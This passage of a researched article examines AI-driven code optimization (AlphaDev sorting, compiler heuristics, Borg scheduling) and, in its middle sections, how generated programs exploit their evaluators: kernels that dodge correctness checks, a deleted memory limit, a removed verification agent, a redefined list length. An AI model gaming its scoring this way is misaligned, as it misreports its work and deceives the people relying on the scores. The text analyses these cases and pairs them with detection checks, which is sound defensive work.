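Mankowitz and colleagues summarize the gain as up to 70% for five elements and roughly 1.7% for more than 250,000. Their full results vary by processor and data type. The table shows the change in running time on random data; negative numbers mean the new code was faster.

| Data type | Elements | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% |
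| 32-bit integers | 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | Not significant |
| 64-bit integers | 5 | −71% | −59% | −74% |
| 64-bit integers | 262,144 | −1.3% | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| Floating-point numbers | 5 | −71% | −59% | −79% |
| Floating-point numbers | 262,144 | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

The 1.7% is the ARM result for 32-bit integers. The average over all nine combinations is about 1%. On the Intel processor, long arrays of floating-point numbers took slightly longer to sort than before.

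The gain shrinks because the new routines handle only small pieces of a large sort. To sort a long array, std::sort splits it around a chosen value and keeps splitting the parts until they are short. Halving 262,144 elements down to single ones takes 18 rounds, each of which passes over the whole array, and the new routines do little of this work. Even a piece of 6 to 30 elements goes to insertion sort, which calls the three-element routine only once.

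The Intel results for 32-bit integers fit this explanation. The new code saves 0.6 to 1.1 nanoseconds per element at every length from 16 elements up. But the total time per element rises from 10.5 nanoseconds for 16 elements to 61.4 for 262,144, so the nearly constant saving shrinks as a percentage of the total.

Most of the large gain on short arrays probably did not come from AlphaDev's discoveries. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and a newly found trick that saves one instruction. But for four elements, the library became 58% to 70% faster on 32-bit integers even though AlphaDev's program is the same length as the human benchmark, which is also branchless. The old library code had branches, so putting the known human program into libc++ could have produced nearly all of that gain.

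### The rewrite of std::sort

Vaish's proposed rewrite used BlockQuickSort, a published method that splits the array without a branch for each element. With AlphaDev's routines already in place, it cut the time to sort 262,144 random 64-bit integers by 53%. In January 2025, LLVM also adopted radix sort, another established method, for integers in the related function std::stable_sort, making it up to ten times faster. Both changes sped up the sorting of long arrays far more than AlphaDev's routines did.

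The rewrite was slower on patterned data, such as arrays already in order. Dionne described a choice between improvements of 40% to 50% and losses of the same size, and did not know how to decide. Vaish then weighted the tests, giving up to 1,000 to random arrays and 1 to every patterned array, and reported a weighted average gain of about 16%. Vaish acknowledged that no data supported these weights. Dionne called them "the missing link" and approved the change without waiting for Vaish to measure the effect in Google's data centers, which Vaish had offered to do.

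The 48 tests on 32-bit integers show an average gain of 13% with Vaish's weights, but an average loss of 18% with equal weights.

Equal weights would also have been a poor choice, because percentages exaggerate the losses. Sorted data take so little time to process that even a large percentage slowdown adds little. For 262,144 elements, the rewrite saved 28.5 nanoseconds per element on random data and lost 0.22 on data already in order. Sorted arrays would have to be about 130 times as common as random ones before the rewrite lost time overall. Arrays that rise and then fall would have to be about eight times as common. Random arrays are probably common enough for the rewrite to save time, but only a record of what programs sort could confirm this.

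### Programs that relied on the old behavior

A microbenchmark measures speed, but replacing a library function can also break programs. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes the bugs that came up during the replacement and relates them to Hyrum's Law, the observation that if a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its behaviors, including those its makers never promised.

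One such behavior is the order of equal elements. If a program sorts customers by city, std::sort may put two customers from the same city in either order. A stable sort keeps them in their original order, but std::sort is not guaranteed to be stable. *For what inputs is std::sort unstable?* (2020) gives a list of 31 numbers to sort with even numbers first. The number 2 starts after both zeros but ends up between them.

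The list probably has that length because the old libc++ used insertion sort for up to 30 elements. Insertion sort keeps equal elements in order, so a programmer who tried std::sort only on short lists would have seen a stable sort every time.

According to LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, Google found a couple of thousand tests that depended on the stability of sorting and related functions. Libc++ now has an optional mode that randomizes the order of equal elements, so developers can find this mistaken dependence before a new algorithm breaks their code.

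A second problem was invalid comparison functions. A caller can supply a function that std::sort uses to check whether one element comes before another. If it wrongly returns true for two equal elements, for example, the sort may run past the end of the array. LLVM's developers removed the rewrite from release 16. In June 2023, Vaish wrote that they had been making changes to reduce this danger and that the rewrite would probably appear in release 17.

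The rewrite also added about 66 kilobytes to the size of Chrome for Android. The Chrome team accepted the increase, and Meta checked its own apps before the change was merged.

AlphaDev's routines carried less of this risk because they were restricted to plain numbers with built-in comparisons. Equal integers are indistinguishable, so their order doesn't matter, and the caller supplies no comparison function that could be invalid.

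### Amdahl's law and the Gemini kernel

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a program. If the part takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then:

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / s

Training Gemini, Google's large language model, involves multiplying large matrices. A small program called a kernel does this by cutting each matrix into tiles. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rule that chooses the tile sizes. The evaluator timed the kernel on Google's AI chips, using matrix shapes collected from real users. The search used half of these shapes, and the other half was held out for testing.

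The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If "23% faster" means the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its time falls by 19%, and it must have taken 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, of training time. If it means the kernel's time falls by 23%, the share is about 4%. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

The evaluator's score may be entirely accurate here, but it covers only a small part of the job. If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time, eliminating that time would shorten training by only 5%. A 1% saving is still valuable when training is expensive, and Google has put the rule into production.

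Novikov and colleagues also report a 32% speedup for FlashAttention, a kernel in a widely used type of neural network, and one of 15% for the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They give no figure for the whole model, so the gain for users is unknown.

The law also gives a rough estimate for AlphaDev. On the Intel processor, AlphaDev made the routines about 71% faster for five elements and a long integer sort 1% faster. If the 71% held for every call, the short routines would account for about 1.4% of the long sort's time. A program that spends a tenth of its time on such sorts would finish 0.1% sooner.

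### Conditions that distort timings

A timing is accurate for the conditions under which it was taken, but those conditions can favor one candidate. Repeated inputs helped the old branching code in the LLVM benchmark. Repetition also keeps a routine's instructions and data in the cache, the processor's fast memory, whereas in a real program other code pushes them out between calls. A longer routine then takes more time to reload and displaces more of the other code, and a microbenchmark measures neither effect. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) warns that microbenchmarks are often poor proxies for large programs that spread their time over many different routines.

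The position of code in memory also affects how fast it runs. *AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 7.3% speedup of Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, from Propeller, a Google tool that works mainly by moving frequently used code closer together. Any change to a program also shifts the code around it, so a new routine might appear 1% faster or slower because the rest of the program moved.

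Repeating the test does not remove this error, because the layout stays the same from run to run. Engineers would have to build the program many times with different layouts to average it out. Even tiny edits can change the timings. In the AlphaDev review, removing the keyword "inline" slowed some tests, although Dionne expected no difference.

Mamatha Ananda and colleagues took unusual care to reduce random variation. They turned off automatic changes in processor speed, the sharing of a processor core between two tasks, and the randomization of memory addresses. They also fixed the clock at 75% of its maximum and ran each candidate ten times. Results then varied by only 0.02% to 0.04% between runs. The drawback is that most users' machines run with those three features on.

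Hardware counters, which record events inside the processor, can also mislead. In the same study, a new layout of the database program Redis reduced the share of cycles in which the processor waited for instructions from 49% to 34%. But the share of the processor's capacity that went to completed instructions, a closer measure of useful work, did not increase.

### Compiler heuristics scored by file size

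A compiler makes many decisions using heuristics, rules of thumb that its developers wrote. One heuristic governs inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program faster and can make the compiled file larger or smaller.

MLGO is a framework that lets neural networks make optimization decisions in the LLVM compiler. Google was already using an MLGO network for inlining when Chen and colleagues built Magellan. Magellan uses AlphaEvolve to write the heuristic as ordinary C++ code, and a separate program then tunes the numbers in that code.

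The first goal was smaller files, which matter for products such as Chrome on Android. Training for the neural network had used the size of randomly sampled pieces of programs. Magellan's evaluator instead built a whole program, an internal Google search application, and measured the size of the finished file. File size is what engineers want to reduce, and it has no timing noise.

After a day and a half, the evolved heuristic made the file 5.2% smaller than LLVM's standard heuristic did. With the separate tuning program, the search passed 5% in about five hours. The gain also held on programs that the search had not used:

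| Test | Evolved heuristic | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Four monthly versions of the same application | 5.75% to 5.95% smaller | Similar or slightly worse |
| More than ten other Google programs | 8.79% smaller on average | 8.52% smaller on average |

The gain did not shrink outside the search, unlike the gains of many evolved bin-packing rules. The score had no noise, which removes one source of the selection effect, and the heuristic relies on facts that hold in most software. For example, it inlines functions that the program calls from only one place, because the compiler can then delete the original. The neural network was about two years old, so the comparison does not show that evolved code is better than a freshly trained network.

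### Compiler heuristics scored by running time

Improving speed was harder. Chen and colleagues timed Clang compiled with each candidate inlining heuristic. A search from scratch with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving while still 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, matched LLVM's heuristic only after about a week. When it started from the older model's best heuristic, it reached a 0.61% speedup.

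That gain is less certain than the reduction in file size, because it comes from the same benchmark that guided the search, and each round tried 40 settings. If the timings had a random error of 0.2%, the best of 1,000 equally good heuristics would appear about 0.65% faster by luck alone.

Chen and colleagues also evolved a rule for register allocation, which means deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. They timed it on a large production search workload. The resulting rule gives every value the same priority and is much simpler than the human-designed rule. The workload ran 0.15% slower with the evolved rule, which they describe as matching the human-designed one.

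Mamatha Ananda and colleagues used Magellan to improve Propeller's rule for arranging code. The existing rule arranges the code within each function, while the evolved one can split functions into many pieces and place pieces of different functions side by side. The search lasted 2.7 days, included 1,200 tuning trials, and timed a sample of 100 of Clang's modules, the separate files that make up its source code.

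On the full Clang build of about 3,000 modules, the new rule was 1.6% faster than the best existing method. Luck in the search explains little of this gain, because with a random error of 0.04%, the best of 1,200 equally good candidates would appear only about 0.13% faster. The final tests also used a different server from the search. When the researchers forced each function's code back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of it came from mixing code from different functions.

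The rule also sped up Redis and the database library LevelDB, but it had no effect on Google Search, the kind of very large program the project was meant to improve. The researchers then retuned its numbers on a Search test workload. The limit that controls which code sequences the rule may split fell from 213 to 53, and the distances over which it considers related code also changed. As with the simple bin-packing rules, the idea transferred to a new workload after someone reset the thresholds.

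With the new numbers, Search ran 0.23% faster than with the layout method Google had in production, a seventh of the gain on Clang. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues consider the Search gain significant at Google's scale, but it comes from a test workload, not a measurement across the company's machines.

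## Programs that exploit their evaluator

A candidate program exploits its evaluator when it scores well because of a flaw in the scoring program, without doing the task any better. Most evaluator errors are instead inaccuracies, such as when a simulator leaves out a delay or repeated inputs make one routine look faster than it is.

The gap between score and deployed performance can be larger when a program exploits its evaluator than when the evaluator is only inaccurate. If a simulator overestimates a scheduling rule's savings by half, the rule still saves something. But a program that computes nothing can get past the correctness test and show a hundredfold speedup, even though its real gain is zero or negative.

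A search can produce a program that exploits its evaluator without anyone intending it, because the search keeps the top scorer even if that program won by triggering a scoring bug by chance.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that searches for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. The models then propose faster versions, and an evaluator times each one and compares its output with PyTorch's. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations and networks.

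Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speedups. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user with discovering that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. They say this happened in "a small percentage of cases". In a public statement quoted in the news article, Sakana AI instead says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company then strengthened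 the evaluator and says this closed many of the loopholes.

Lange and colleagues say they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. They missed the flaw, which an outsider later found. They now recommend thorough testing and careful human review before anyone deploys a generated kernel.

The exploit casts more doubt on the largest speedups than on the median, because a few fake results barely change a median. The version of the paper that describes the exploit still reports both the median speedup of 1.52 and the speedups of 50 or more.

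A very large speedup can be real. One of the operations with a speedup of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes a million multiplications, while the general method takes a billion. A kernel that uses this shortcut is faster than a baseline that doesn't, but a competent engineer would use it anyway, so the gain in practice could be close to nothing.

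### Rerunning the search on KernelBench

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI examined the problem more systematically in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

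If these speedups are ordinary averages, the excluded tasks accounted for at least 77% of the total gain. Some kernels passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A single fake speedup of 120 times raises the average over 200 tasks by about 0.6.

The drop doesn't measure how many kernels were exploits, because some kernels for the excluded tasks may have been sound, and some for the remaining tasks may have exploited flaws that nobody noticed. The drop also comes from a new run, so it doesn't correct the February figures.

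METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's tasks, as Lange and colleagues report. The problems include:

- **Tiny outputs.** If every correct value is smaller than the error the test tolerates, a kernel that returns only zeros passes.
- **Outputs that hardly vary.** If different random inputs give nearly the same answer, a kernel can return a stored one.
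- **Inefficient baselines.** The kernel may be correct, but its speedup is overstated because the PyTorch version does unnecessary work.
- **Overhead in the timing.** For small kernels, the time the ordinary processor spends launching the work can exceed the time the GPU spends doing it.

Only the zeros and the stored answers are clear cases of exploitation. An inefficient baseline inflates the score of an honest kernel too.

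*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, lists other patterns. Some programs call an existing library function instead of containing a new kernel, and others contain a new kernel but never run it. These programs return correct results, so they would do no harm in use, but the search gets credit for a kernel it did not produce. A more serious pattern is an empty kernel whose output area overlaps memory that already holds the right answer. The evaluator reads that answer and accepts it, although the kernel would return garbage in a real program.

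### A stricter benchmark

Lange and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input configurations, instead of the single one KernelBench uses, and also varies the network's starting values. It measures running time in more than one way and covers the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a network's weights.

On the new benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. These speedups are far below 50 or 120 times and easier to believe, though the tasks also differ.

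The stricter tests did not remove overfitting, because the search still measured speed for only one input size. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance at other sizes, while kernels for a block of an image-recognition network kept their advantage. The kernels for the simple operations computed the right answer and were fast at the size the search had used, so they were not exploits.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* had AI agents improve code using one set of tests, then scored the results on tasks the agents could not see. It covered three leading models, five agent designs and thousands of runs. The study found that 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. These figures count overfitting and exploitation together.

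The share also rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The theory of selection predicts this rise when an evaluator has rare flaws, but overfitting also grows as a search continues. The figures are therefore good evidence that visible gains often fail to carry over, but they don't show how often a flaw in the scoring program is the cause. They also exclude any exploit that works equally well on the hidden tasks.

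### Cases from evolutionary search

Simulators and scoring formulas for system design have similar loopholes. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues evolved a team of language-model agents that write software together. Some candidates scored highly by skipping a required stage of the evaluation pipeline.

Another run shows how such a loophole can arise from the scoring formula alone. The score was 1/(1 + number of failures), where an automatic annotator counted the failures of a team of agents, including failures to verify its work. A team with four failures, one of them in verification, would score 1/5, or 0.20. Removing the verifying agent would leave three failures and raise the score to 0.25.

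Once the search could change the number and types of agents, it removed the verification agent. This is one of the few cases with an independent measure of the harm, because Cheng and colleagues also measured how often each team completed its programming tasks, which is closer to the real goal. The original team succeeded 40% of the time and two evolved versions 47% and 53%, but the version without verification succeeded only 30%.

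*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up, describes an exploit in load balancing for a "mixture of experts", a neural network made of many smaller networks called experts. The program was supposed to spread the experts' work evenly over several GPUs. One candidate balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

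Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have met the same problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported a program that created its own type of list and changed the meaning of the list's length.

Suppose the task is to find the largest set of points with some property, and the evaluator counts the points by taking the length of a list. These programs are written in Python, where a program can define a new type of list and choose what length it returns, so it can raise its score without finding any more points.

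AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but this exploit worked without changing it, because the evaluator's code relied on an object that the candidate had supplied. Even in mathematics, a score matches the goal only if the code measures what its author intended.

Bäuerle and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report that programs often exploited the evaluator in AlphaEvolve experiments. Before each experiment, a language model checks the setup for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but the searches still found new ones. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating" often enough to be a regular concern. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve typically ran a short experiment, looked for loopholes in the results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

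### Limited edits and full rewrites

Exploitation also depends on how much of a program the language model may change. Some search systems ask for limited edits to a marked section of the code, while others let the model rewrite the whole file. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng et al.) reports that full rewrites led to more frequent and subtler exploitation.

In one task, the program had to assign language models to GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. The AI model writing the program rewrote it in full and deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Checking the limit then caused an error, but the new program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. If the AI model had been allowed to edit only a marked section of the program, the variable could have been kept outside that section.

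In the other task, the program had to find inexpensive routes for copying data to several cloud regions. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path. A full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

The mechanism is plausible and both examples fit it, but Cheng and colleagues give no counts for either kind of edit, so the size of the effect is unknown. Limiting edits would also not have blocked every exploit, because deciding how to treat each expert is part of the load-balancing task. A program could neglect 97% of the experts without changing any code outside its marked section.

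Full rewrites let a search try programs with a very different structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also advise first removing from the file any code that the search has no reason to change.

### What the published figures count

Case reports show that programs exploit their evaluators in several kinds of search, including when specialists wrote the evaluator. The reports can't establish how often this happens, because people report only the exploits they notice and record the others as improvements.

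The available percentages have clear denominators, but none of the denominators is a set of deployed designs.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, as reported by Lange and colleagues | KernelBench tasks with problems | About 40 of 250 (16%) |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | KernelBench optimizations that improved only the visible score | 73.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, *Barbarians at the Gate* | Failures due to flawed algorithms, including exploits | About one sixth of failures |

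Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge 420 records of runs. They estimate that about a third of failures were programs that did not run properly and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth includes exploits along with overfitting, ignored constraints and trivial changes, so exploits made up less than a sixth of failures. The estimate includes only exploits that the judging model identified.

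An audit outside design search found a similar share of flawed tests. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. Given only the task description, leading models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%. A model that is just trying to do the task may exploit fewer.

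The rate among deployed designs could be much lower than any of these, because engineers usually test a design again before using it. An empty kernel would fail as soon as a real program used its output. Exploits that omit something less visible, such as a rarely used safeguard, could go undetected for longer.

### Which checks catch which flaws

No single check catches all of these exploits. For each flaw, the table lists a check that should catch it and one that can miss it.

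| Flaw | Check that should catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The program returns a stored answer | Fresh inputs that change the correct answer | More runs on the same inputs |
| An empty kernel picks up the right answer from memory | Computing the reference answer in a separate process | Fresh inputs |
| The program does the work when tested but not when timed | Checking the outputs of the timed runs | A correctness test before the timing |
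| The program interferes with the clock | Timing from a separate process | Any test of correctness |
| The output misreports its own size | Converting the output to plain data before scoring | Write-protecting the evaluator |
| The program omits part of the job | An explicit test for that part, or human reading | Any measure of speed or cost |

Testing on fresh inputs is the simplest defense, but it doesn't stop the empty kernel, because the evaluator computes a new reference answer for each input and the kernel can reuse that answer too. Running the reference in a separate process prevents the kernel from accessing the answer.

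An evaluator that tests correctness and measures speed in separate runs can be exploited if it checks only the correctness test's outputs. A program that can tell the runs apart could do the full work in the correctness test and skip it in the timed runs. The evaluator therefore also needs to check outputs from the timed runs, using inputs the program has not seen.

Repeating a run on the same input can reveal another kind of fault. Wafer, a company that tests AI-written kernels, describes a kernel that used more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available. It failed without an error message and read whatever data lay beyond the limit. Those data changed between runs, so Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This test can also reject a sound kernel that adds numbers in a varying order, because the order slightly changes the rounding.

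Hardware limits provide a check on reported speedups that does not depend on the evaluator's code. Suppose a kernel must read one gigabyte from a GPU's main memory and write one gigabyte back, and the memory can transfer 3,000 gigabytes per second. The kernel needs at least 2/3,000 of a second, or 0.67 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 1 millisecond, no correct kernel can be more than 1.5 times as fast, and a reported speedup of 10 must be an error or an exploit. The KernelBench update includes a guideline for judging whether performance claims make sense. But such checks catch only impossible results, so they would miss a fake speedup of 1.3.

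People who read the code can catch flaws that nobody thought to test for, such as a deleted memory limit. Reading works best when the search changes a small section of code. AlphaEvolve's programs can exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues seldom read them in full. They instead looked at the objects the programs had constructed, pictures of those objects, and charts of the score over time.

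Language models can read far more code than people can, but in published tests they are not yet reliable enough to replace human reviewers. Lange and colleagues tuned models to recognize incorrect kernels before the kernels were run. On sets where half the kernels were incorrect, so that guessing would score 50%, the models judged 82% of kernels correctly for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors. These tests covered ordinary mistakes and used models from 2025. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking agents to criticize their own work sometimes cut the share of KernelBench gains that failed to carry over by 17 to 19 percentage points. It did not consistently help on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

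## Production reports on scheduling and chip layouts

Google has put several AI-discovered designs into use and published some of the results. Only such reports can provide direct measurements of deployed performance, but they come from the company that built the search systems, and most give few details.

### The scoring rule for Borg

The Borg system assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A job needs processor cores and memory on the same machine. If a machine has 20 free cores but no free memory, no job can use those cores, and engineers call them stranded.

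Among the machines with enough of both, Borg gives the job to the one with the highest score, although it also takes other objectives into account. AlphaEvolve rewrote the function that computes this score. Let c be the number of cores the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory. Novikov and colleagues give the evolved function, which in this notation is:

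score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms penalize imbalance. Their sum is 2 when the job would take equal shares of the free cores and free memory, and it grows as the shares become more unequal. The other two terms, c and m, are smaller on a machine with more free capacity.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory (GB) | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
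|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 | −3.25 |
| B | 8 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 |

Machine B has the higher score and gets the job. A second job that needs 6 cores and 48 gigabytes would then fit on A. If the first job had gone to A, the two machines would have had 12 cores and 80 gigabytes free between them, but neither could have taken the second job, because A would have had too few cores and B too little memory.

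The formula also favors the emptier of two equally balanced machines. A machine with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes free would score −2.5 and beat both A and B. Best fit would instead choose the fullest machine. Filling partly used machines keeps others empty, which is useful for very large jobs and for maintenance. Novikov and colleagues report the rule's effect on stranded resources but not on the number of empty machines.

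Unlike FunSearch's bin-packing rules, this scheduling rule has no fixed thresholds, so its scores stay the same if every job and machine doubles in size. It also has no tuned constants, which gives a search fewer ways to overfit.

### The 0.7% figure

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was then using and searched for a better one in Google's simulator. The best candidate beat the existing rule in the held-out test, and Google deployed it across its whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results". On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues announced in May 2025 that it had been in production for over a year.

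For a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% would be 7,000 machines. The claim that the simulator predicted this gain well is plausible, because stranding depends mainly on job sizes and on when jobs start and stop, which a simulator can take from records. Chip placement is harder to score because the placer's proxy cost has to predict what a layout tool will do later.

Outsiders can't check the claim, however, because important information is not public:

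- **The simulator and its prediction.** Google has published the measured gain but not the simulated one, so nobody else can calculate the proxy gap.
- **The old rule.** According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg began with a variant of a method called Enhanced Parallel Virtual Machine and now uses a hybrid that tries to reduce gaps in resource use. Google has not said exactly which rule AlphaEvolve started from. A gain of 0.7% over a highly tuned rule would be more impressive than the same gain over best fit.
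- **The method of measurement and its uncertainty.** The total amount of work in a data center changes constantly, so Google must have estimated what would have happened under the old rule.
- **Variation between data centers.** An average gain of 0.7% could include places where the new rule does worse.
- **What counts as recovered.** Users often request more than their jobs need, in over 90% of cases according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers*. A percentage of requested resources may differ from a percentage of useful work.

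Such variation can be large in production. Karimi and colleagues cite a rule that Microsoft used to route traffic on its wide-area network. For one traffic pattern, the rule served 40% less demand than the best possible routing.

### Reasons for a short rule

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a neural network in the scheduler. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also say that code is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, and call these qualities essential for such a critical system.

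A readable rule also makes it easier to find errors that the evaluator missed. An engineer can see from the formula that the rule favors emptier machines and can ask whether that is acceptable, even if the simulator's score doesn't account for empty machines. With a neural network, engineers would have to test many cases to find the same preference. This advantage depends on the rule being simple as well as being code, because some code is hard to read, such as FunSearch's rule for Weibull item sizes.

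Another team working on Borg also had to use explainable models. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that predicts how long jobs will run. The team started with a lookup table, found it too inaccurate, and settled on a set of decision trees as the best compromise between accuracy and explainability.

They compiled the model into Borg itself. A separate prediction service would have run on machines that Borg manages, so each system would have depended on the other.

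### How Google measured NILAS

That scheduler is NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime-Aware Scheduling). Engineers designed its rule by hand, so it is not an AI-discovered design in the same sense as AlphaEvolve's. But Google has published much more about its evaluation, and the results show how closely a simulator of Borg can match production.

NILAS assigns virtual machines (VMs), which are shares of a physical machine that cloud customers rent. A physical machine, or host, becomes empty only when its last VM stops, so NILAS tries to put each new VM on a host that other VMs will keep busy for at least as long as the new one runs.

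The model updates its predictions as a VM runs. For one type of VM, the expected remaining lifetime was 0.2 days at the start, four days if the VM was still running after a day, and ten days if it was still running after a week. These updates keep the scheduler from relying on a wrong prediction for long.

NILAS affects the choice of host only when several hosts tie on the criteria that Borg ranks higher. The main measure for NILAS is the percentage of empty hosts.

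Ling and colleagues tested NILAS in two ways. In some pools, they applied it to half the hosts and compared the two halves. Changes in demand affect both halves, so the comparison largely cancels them out. In other pools, they applied NILAS to every host and used a statistical model to forecast how many hosts would have been empty without it. They also used the whole-pool tests to check that splitting a pool did not distort the results.

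| Pilot | Comparison | Increase in empty hosts (percentage points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, wave 1 | Half against half | 2.3 | p = 0.01 |
| C2, wave 2, first pool | Half against half | 2.7 | p < 0.01 |
| C2, wave 2, second pool | Half against half | 9.2 | p < 0.01 |
| C2, wave 3 | Whole pool against forecast | 4.9 | 0.54 to 9.2 |
| E2, wave 1 | Whole pool against forecast | 6.1 | 1.9 to 10.0 |

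C2 and E2 are VM product families. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if NILAS had no effect, and the ranges are 95% intervals. All five pilots showed a gain, but the largest gain was four times the smallest.

### Simulation and production for NILAS

The simulator ran Borg's actual scheduling code on records of VMs starting and stopping. Ling and colleagues checked it against production and found that simulated average processor use was within 1.6% of the true figure. Much of the difference came from hosts that Google had added to or removed from the pools. This kind of error probably affects competing rules about equally, so it should mostly cancel out in comparisons between them.

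In simulations of 24 C2 pools over seven weeks, NILAS increased the share of empty hosts by an average of 6.1 percentage points. When Google deployed NILAS fleet-wide for one VM family, the share rose by 4 points. If that family was C2, the measured gain was about two thirds of the simulated one. Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the simulated pools and the rest of the fleet.

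This is probably a harmless level error, since NILAS was still clearly better than the old scheduler. But Ling and colleagues say that the fleet data "confirmed" their simulation, even though the two figures differ by a third. Novikov and colleagues use the same word for the AlphaEvolve rule without giving the simulated figure, so the simulator could have overestimated that rule's gain by a similar amount.

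The NILAS study also shows how hard it is to measure an effect as small as 0.7%. In its whole-pool C2 pilot, stranded processor capacity fell by 3% (95% interval 0.49% to 5.5%) and stranded memory fell by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%).

If these figures are percentage points of capacity, a gain of 0.7 points in processor capacity would be too small to distinguish from noise in a single pool. Averaged over about 14 independent, equally noisy pools, the gain would be two standard errors from zero. Google has many more pools than that, so it could have measured a gain of this size reliably.

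Google cannot measure stranding by comparing two halves of a pool, because its stranding figures are accurate only for entire pools. To calculate them, Google takes the current state of a pool, simulates adding typical VMs until no more fit, and counts whatever remains free as stranded.

If Google measured the AlphaEvolve rule this way, the 0.7% depends on an assumption about which jobs would arrive next. The fleet measurement and the search simulator could then share an error. For example, both would overestimate the rule's value if future jobs needed more memory than assumed.

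NILAS entered production in early 2024, and AlphaEvolve's rule was in use by May of that year. If Google introduced both in the same pools at about the same time, a before-and-after comparison could credit one with part of the other's effect. Comparing two halves of a pool would avoid this, as long as the halves differed in only one of the two changes.

Production also exposed problems unrelated to the design's quality. In an early deployment of NILAS, engineers monitoring the scheduler found that it was calling the prediction model incorrectly. Ling and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate for several months, but that keeping its accuracy high required retraining roughly every month because workloads changed. AlphaEvolve's rule has no model to retrain, but a change in the mix of jobs could still reduce its advantage.

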